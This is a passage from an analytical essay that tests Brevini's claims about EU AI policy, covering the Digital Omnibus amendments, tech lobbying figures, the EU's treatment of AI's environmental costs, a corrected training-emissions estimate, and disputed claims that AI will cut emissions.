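There are plenty of alternatives, which is evidence against the claim that the myths keep them out of sight. The AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) is a collection of proposals for challenging concentrated power in the technology industry. The Green European Journal suggests stronger competition law, publicly owned computing power, open models, and public funding that depends on social and ecological goals. Some people with such ideas have access to the Commission. Bria, for example, advises it and leads the EuroStack project, and she argues in *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty* for building European digital infrastructure.

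The philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton thinks the critics have had far too much influence. In *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, he argues that Europe fell behind because of over-regulation and a "Critique Industry that monopolized both academia and public discourse". He complains that the EU now has AI regulation "but not much AI to regulate". His evidence is mostly a panel discussion in Venice, where he felt he alone wanted Europe to build AI, and a comparison with Germany's rejection of nuclear power. That is too little to show that critics have a monopoly. Still, if conferences are full of AI critics, it is hard to believe that nobody can imagine an alternative.

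A defender of Brevini can reply that hegemony can persist despite published criticism, as long as officials keep treating adoption by private firms as the default. For example, Csernatoni (2025) warns in *The EU's AI Power Play* that the EU's turn to deregulation could erode democratic oversight, but her remedies include more investment and European infrastructure, so she too assumes that Europe should have a lot of AI.

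This reply treats silence as proof of hegemony and dissent as proof only that the powerful tolerate it, so no evidence could show that Brevini is wrong. She doesn't say what would count against her argument. An open discussion of ownership in an EU strategy would, but none of the papers she quotes contains one. A law that took control away from the leading firms despite their opposition would too. The AI Act goes some way towards that, because it limits what those firms may do.

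### The Digital Omnibus and the lobbying figures

The EU has since reopened its digital laws, which provides a further test of this argument. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of two regulations, one amending the AI Act and the other amending data law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Oleart and Flores Moleón see the package as accelerating the EU's existing pro-industry course. Writing in August 2026, they describe it as not yet adopted, although the regulation amending the AI Act was already law by then.

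Members of the European Parliament approved that half by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release of 16 June, *AI Act* (2026). The governments gave their final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The main rules for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028.

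Lobbying could explain why companies gained time, but so could the delay in technical standards. The European bodies that write them had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for the high-risk rules appeared only in October 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to obey rules whose practical meaning was still unsettled. The same amendment banned AI tools that undress people in photographs and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real". A critic of over-regulation would probably be less disappointed if industry had dictated the law.

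The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the national governments had agreed on a position on the data half, which they must now negotiate with the Parliament. They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so no data would lose the law's protection through a narrower definition. But they would also open up personal data for training AI, Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission had proposed the package without a full assessment of its effects. Brevini's account of urgency would predict this kind of haste.

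There is evidence of lobbying on this law that is much more closely tied to EU drafting than university grants are. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, describes a large campaign by technology companies to weaken data protection, with support from Germany and Ireland. He writes for LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns against corporate influence. LobbyControl and its partner Corporate Europe Observatory estimate that businesses spend at least €381.7 million a year on EU lobbying, up 7.8 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *From potato chips to silicon chips*. That total covers all industries, but Eydlin (2026) reports in *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen* that technology and finance spent the most.

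*Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* count of companies' meetings with members of the European Parliament and Commission officials since the 2024 election. Google had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any single European company.

These numbers show access on a scale that few charities or unions could match, but not what the companies got for it, and they come from years after the documents Brevini studied. They also fit one half of her argument better than the other, because a firm that rules by consent has little need to send people to 302 meetings. The spending suggests that the companies expect opposition and think they could lose, as they partly did when the governments kept the definition of personal data. Brevini could answer that the meetings concern details, such as which data a company may use for training, and that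 nobody there proposes public ownership of the models. Researchers would need records of what the two sides discussed to check this.

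## The argument that AI's environmental costs are hidden

Brevini's second conclusion is about AI's physical side. Chips, cables and cooling plants take metals, electricity and water to build and run, and they end up as waste. In Verdegem's collection, she argues that people who see AI as a "magic, divine hand" lose sight of this machinery, and she describes the environmental question as "consistently and artfully ignored". In the hospital example, the doctors see a result on a screen but not the data centre that produced it or the mine that supplied the metal. A board that thinks of AI as pure intelligence has little reason to ask about either.

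Brevini doesn't say who ignored AI's environmental costs. Her only source for the phrase is her own 2020 article *Black Boxes, Not Green*, which argued that public discourse on AI "systematically avoids" considering them. That claim was about public debate in general, but in the chapter she applied it to the EU without quoting any EU document in support. Her book *Is AI Good for the Planet?* (2021) discusses the environmental damage at more length.

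### Mentioned, but not measured

Jurzyca (2020), a conservative Slovak member of the European Parliament, made much the same complaint as Brevini in a written question, *Carbon footprint of artificial intelligence (AI)*. On 19 February 2020 the Commission had published a "digital package" that included the White Paper. In it, officials estimated that information and communication technology used 5 to 9 per cent of the world's electricity and produced 2 per cent of its CO2 emissions. Jurzyca objected that the Commission had stressed the benefits of AI without evaluating AI's own footprint, and asked whether it had, or planned, a study of both.

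The Commission did have plans for the digital sector as a whole. In June 2020 the commissioner for the internal market answered a similar question from another member. In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, Breton (2020) promised measures to make data centres climate neutral by 2030 and electronic devices easier to repair. He said estimates of the sector's share of total emissions ranged from 2 to 3.8 per cent, but he did not mention AI.

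Other EU texts did address AI's environmental costs. In the White Paper itself, the Commission wrote that the "environmental impact of AI systems needs to be duly considered" throughout their life cycle and along the supply chain. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch later cited this passage in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), its case for ecological transparency. The High-Level Expert Group had gone further in 2019. It made "societal and environmental well-being" one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI and asked developers to examine the energy they used in training and to choose less harmful options. In a trial checklist at the end of its guidelines, it also asked whether they had a way to measure their systems' environmental impact.

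"Ignored" is the wrong word for both documents, which Brevini had read and quotes in support of her myths. But the Expert Group's environmental requirement was voluntary, and the Commission left it out when the White Paper listed the legal requirements being considered for high-risk AI. That list kept the group's concerns about data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Officials had mentioned AI's environmental impact but had not published an estimate of it or proposed requiring anyone to reduce it. This charge is more accurate than Brevini's and fairly serious, since in the same years the Commission gave detailed estimates of what AI would add to the economy.

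Her wording also dated quickly. A European Parliament committee held a hearing on AI and the EU's climate programme on 27 January 2021, according to the Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on Artificial Intelligence and the Green Deal* (2021). *The role of Artificial Intelligence in the European Green Deal*, an Öko-Institut study that the committee requested, warned that AI's environmental effects could jeopardise the programme. It came out in May 2021, four months before Brevini's chapter.

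"Artfully" is harder to defend than "ignored" because it implies that somebody meant to hide the costs, and Brevini has no evidence that the Commission did. The word suits some companies better. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, reports that none of the large technology firms discloses how much of its growing energy demand comes from AI. Google has published the emissions of a single chatbot query but not those of the whole service, although if it can calculate the first, it could presumably estimate the second.

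### What EU law requires

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes. In June 2023, as Perez, Celeste and Quintavalla point out in *Greening AI*, the Parliament added a duty to disclose energy consumption. A weaker form survived the negotiations with the national governments. A separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, covers data centres.

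| Provision | What it asks for | Force | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | A known or estimated figure for the model's energy consumption | Binding, with an exemption for many open-source models | Regulators, on request |
| AI Act, technical standards | Ways to reduce the resources that AI systems use | The Commission must request the standards; companies may choose whether to follow them | Anyone who obtains the standard |
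| AI Act, codes of conduct | Assessing and reducing environmental impact | Voluntary | Depends on the code |
| Energy Efficiency Directive | Yearly figures on energy, water, waste heat and renewable power from data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Binding | Regulators; the EU database gives the public totals |

None of these provisions limits how much energy a model or a data centre may use. González Casares (2024), a Socialist member of the Parliament, exaggerated when he complained in a parliamentary question, *AI and energy consumption*, that the Act had no provisions on energy. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, was more accurate in *AI for Good*, which described the Act's approach to the environment as "mostly voluntary". By August 2028 the Commission must report on progress with energy-efficient models and consider whether binding measures are necessary.

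The Directive produces more data than the AI Act, but the data is of limited use for learning about AI because operators report on whole data centres and don't separate AI from email or video. Under rules from 2024, the Commission also keeps the figures for individual centres in its database confidential. A hospital could not use that database to find out what its scan-reading system consumed.

Stricter rules were still an ambition in May 2026. In Agence Europe's *European Commission says development of AI, cloud computing and digital infrastructures*, a spokesperson said that data centres used about 3 per cent of electricity and that the Commission wanted "to ensure" that their expansion fitted the EU's climate objectives. The same month, the French telecommunications regulator, Arcep (2026), complained of a continuing "dearth of available data" on the environmental impact of generative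 AI. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, now makes an argument close to Brevini's. In *Artificial intelligence and sustainable consumption in Europe*, it warns that badly governed AI could reinforce resource-intensive ways of living, market concentration and inequality.

### The eco-political economy of AI

Since 2021, Brevini has worked on a framework, which she calls the "eco-political economy of AI", for counting these costs. The latest version is in Brevini (2026), in *Between Power and Nature*. She keeps political economy's usual questions about ownership and power, adds the environment, and follows AI along its supply chain.

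The chain begins with mining companies extracting the metals for chips and batteries, often in former colonies. Brevini argues that the colonial pattern persists when the profits go elsewhere and the damage stays. Building and running AI models then uses electricity and cooling water and causes carbon emissions. The last stage is waste. Rich countries send many of their discarded devices to poorer ones, and Brevini thinks the AI boom is adding to this waste because companies replace their servers whenever a better chip comes out.

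She also borrows four headings from the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, who used them to study the harms of climate policy. Suppose a company builds a data centre in a dry region. "Enclosure" is the company acquiring water rights that used to be public, "exclusion" is the planners never consulting the local farmers, "encroachment" is the falling water table, and "entrenchment" is the heaviest losses falling on families who were already poor. Engineers who report only a carbon figure miss all four harms. Brevini acknowledges that researchers have not yet applied Sovacool's headings directly to AI, and she doesn't work through a case herself.

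Several of the numbers she uses in the framework are about something other than AI. She cites a Commission forecast that EU demand for lithium will rise by 3,500 per cent by 2050, but that demand is mainly for batteries, mostly for electric cars. The 62 million tonnes of electronic waste the world produced in 2022 include fridges and televisions. She also connects a 34 per cent rise in Microsoft's water use between 2021 and 2022 with the launch of generative AI services. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so its use can explain almost none of that increase, although training models before the launch may explain some.

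Petersen (2022) had already objected in *Book review*, an essay for the journal *Prometheus*, that Brevini's book sometimes attributed the entire IT industry's footprint to AI. Engineers have told her the same. In *Q&A*, an interview with Eco-Business, she replies that AI is "embedded in the entire global supply chain" and that the AI boom drives the surge in discarded chips.

Her reply justifies counting only a share of the chain. The total for the hospital's system should include the electricity it uses and part of the environmental damage from making and scrapping the servers it runs on, but not the scanner, which the hospital would own anyway. Working out such shares is tedious and depends on data that companies mostly keep to themselves, which is a good argument for compulsory disclosure. Until somebody works them out, totals for the whole electronics industry give at best an upper limit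 on the damage due to AI.

Petersen was also unconvinced by one of the book's main arguments, that AI harms the planet by making people consume more. He found it plausible, since better advertising and cheaper goods ought to raise sales, but Brevini gave little evidence for it and he knew of little elsewhere. Consumption was growing long before AI. He also noted that part of the economic gain McKinsey expected from AI would come from firms taking customers from one another, which would not necessarily increase total sales.

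Petersen's broader criticism was that mining damage and toxic waste are symptoms of an economy built on profit and growth, so her title might as well have been "Is the economy good for the planet?" Brevini could accept most of that, because she blames capitalism too, but it leaves her with the harder question of how much worse AI makes things than they would be without it. Petersen also thought she wrote too little about how AI can help, such as by optimising energy use, monitoring deforestation and predicting when a wind turbine needs repair.

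### The 284 tonnes, and the total

In her 2026 article, Brevini writes that training one common language model emits 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, which she compares to the lifetime emissions of five American cars. The number comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It was their estimate for a neural architecture search, an automated procedure that tries thousands of designs to find a good one, not for training a single model. For training BERT, a language model widely used at the time, they estimated about 0.65 tonnes, less than 1/400 of that figure.

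The estimate was too high even for the search, which Google had carried out. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated the emissions as 3.2 tonnes. The Amherst researchers had assumed ordinary graphics chips, an average data centre and full-size models in every trial, whereas Google had used more efficient chips and data centres and had run the trials on small models. Google has an interest in a low figure, but it also had the records, and the Amherst team had to work from what Google had published.

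Brevini's general point still holds after the correction. In the same paper, Patterson and colleagues estimated 552 tonnes for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which is almost twice the number she uses. She could have correctly cited that estimate instead. Strubell has since written about this kind of mistake with Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues in *Misinformation by Omission*. They argue that developers have become less open about environmental impact while demand for figures has grown, so rough estimates circulate without their context.

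The electricity used by all data centres is more informative than the amount used in any single training run. In 2024 data centres used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Joshi cites, and their consumption had grown four times as fast as overall electricity use since 2017. The IEA expects it to more than double by 2030, from about 415 terawatt-hours to about 945, slightly more than Japan uses now. Data centres used about 3 per cent of Europe's electricity in 2024, and Eunews reports that the European Environment Agency expects their demand there to nearly double as well.

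These figures cover every kind of computing, and 1.5 per cent is a small part of the world's electricity. But that share is an average, and the load is unevenly spread. European data centres cluster around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, where they compete for grid capacity with homes, factories and electric cars.

### Whether AI will cut more than it emits

The first of Brevini's three myths includes the promise that AI will help to fight climate change. If AI does help, its emissions might be justified, though people who live near the mines and data centres would still suffer the local harm.

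In 2025, the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues made the strongest recent case that AI could reduce emissions overall. They calculated that by 2035 it could cut annual emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in three areas: electricity, meat and dairy, and passenger cars. They estimated that data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year, so even the lowest estimated reduction is twice the highest estimated increase. But the reductions are less certain than the increase, because companies are already building the data centres, whereas much of the reduction depends on AI making products such as meat substitutes and electric cars good enough for people to switch to them sooner.

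In a presentation that Joshi quotes, the IEA also said that the possible savings would exceed the emissions "if we were to put in place the right conditions" for widespread use of AI in the energy sector. Governments would have to create those conditions, and the data centres will use electricity whether or not governments do so.

Google has made a much weaker version of the argument to the EU. It claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, and repeated the claim in a policy roadmap for the EU in April 2025. Joshi traced the number to a 2021 blog post in which the consultancy BCG extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". This is better evidence for Brevini than most of what she offers herself, because it shows a leading company presenting European policymakers with an unsupported promise that AI would rescue the climate while its own data centres were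 expanding.

Joshi, a climate analyst, then tested such promises more systematically. He collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions from eight prominent sources, including the IEA, Google and Microsoft, and recorded the evidence given for each. Only 26 per cent cited published academic research, and 36 per cent cited nothing at all. Another 29 per cent relied on corporate publications. For example, the IEA said that AI could avoid up to half of the waste in building materials, citing the website of a company that sells cost estimates.

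The audit has limits. Beyond Fossil Fuels and other environmental groups commissioned and published it in February 2026, and one of them announced in *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (Thorne, 2026) that "74% of industry's claims" were unproven. A claim without an academic citation may still be correct. Joshi gave every claim equal weight, so a minor saving in an office building counts as much as a change to a national grid. Most importantly, he did not examine the modelling by Stern's team or the IEA behind estimates in billions of tonnes, so the audit does not support his conclusion that a net benefit "lacks any credible basis".

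Joshi's more useful finding is that 150 of the 154 claims concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as programs that forecast wind or recognise objects in images, or narrow uses of generative systems. Only four concerned general chatbots and assistants, and all four came from one Microsoft publication. Yet he cites scenarios by Schneider Electric, an energy technology company, in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. In the claims he collected, therefore, the systems said to save emissions are mostly different from the ones that cause them. The division may become less sharp, since general-purpose models now do a good deal of scientific work and could contribute to better batteries or materials.

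A government can therefore pay for better wind forecasts without encouraging every public office to adopt a chatbot. Brevini makes a similar distinction in the *Eco-Business* interview, where she supports AI for medical diagnosis but asks whether anyone needs a data centre to turn a résumé into a poem. By her standard, the hospital could probably keep its scan-reading system. In 2018 the Commission wrote that "AI" was helping to fight climate change. Because it used one term for all these systems, readers could not tell which ones Europe would have to build to get the benefit.
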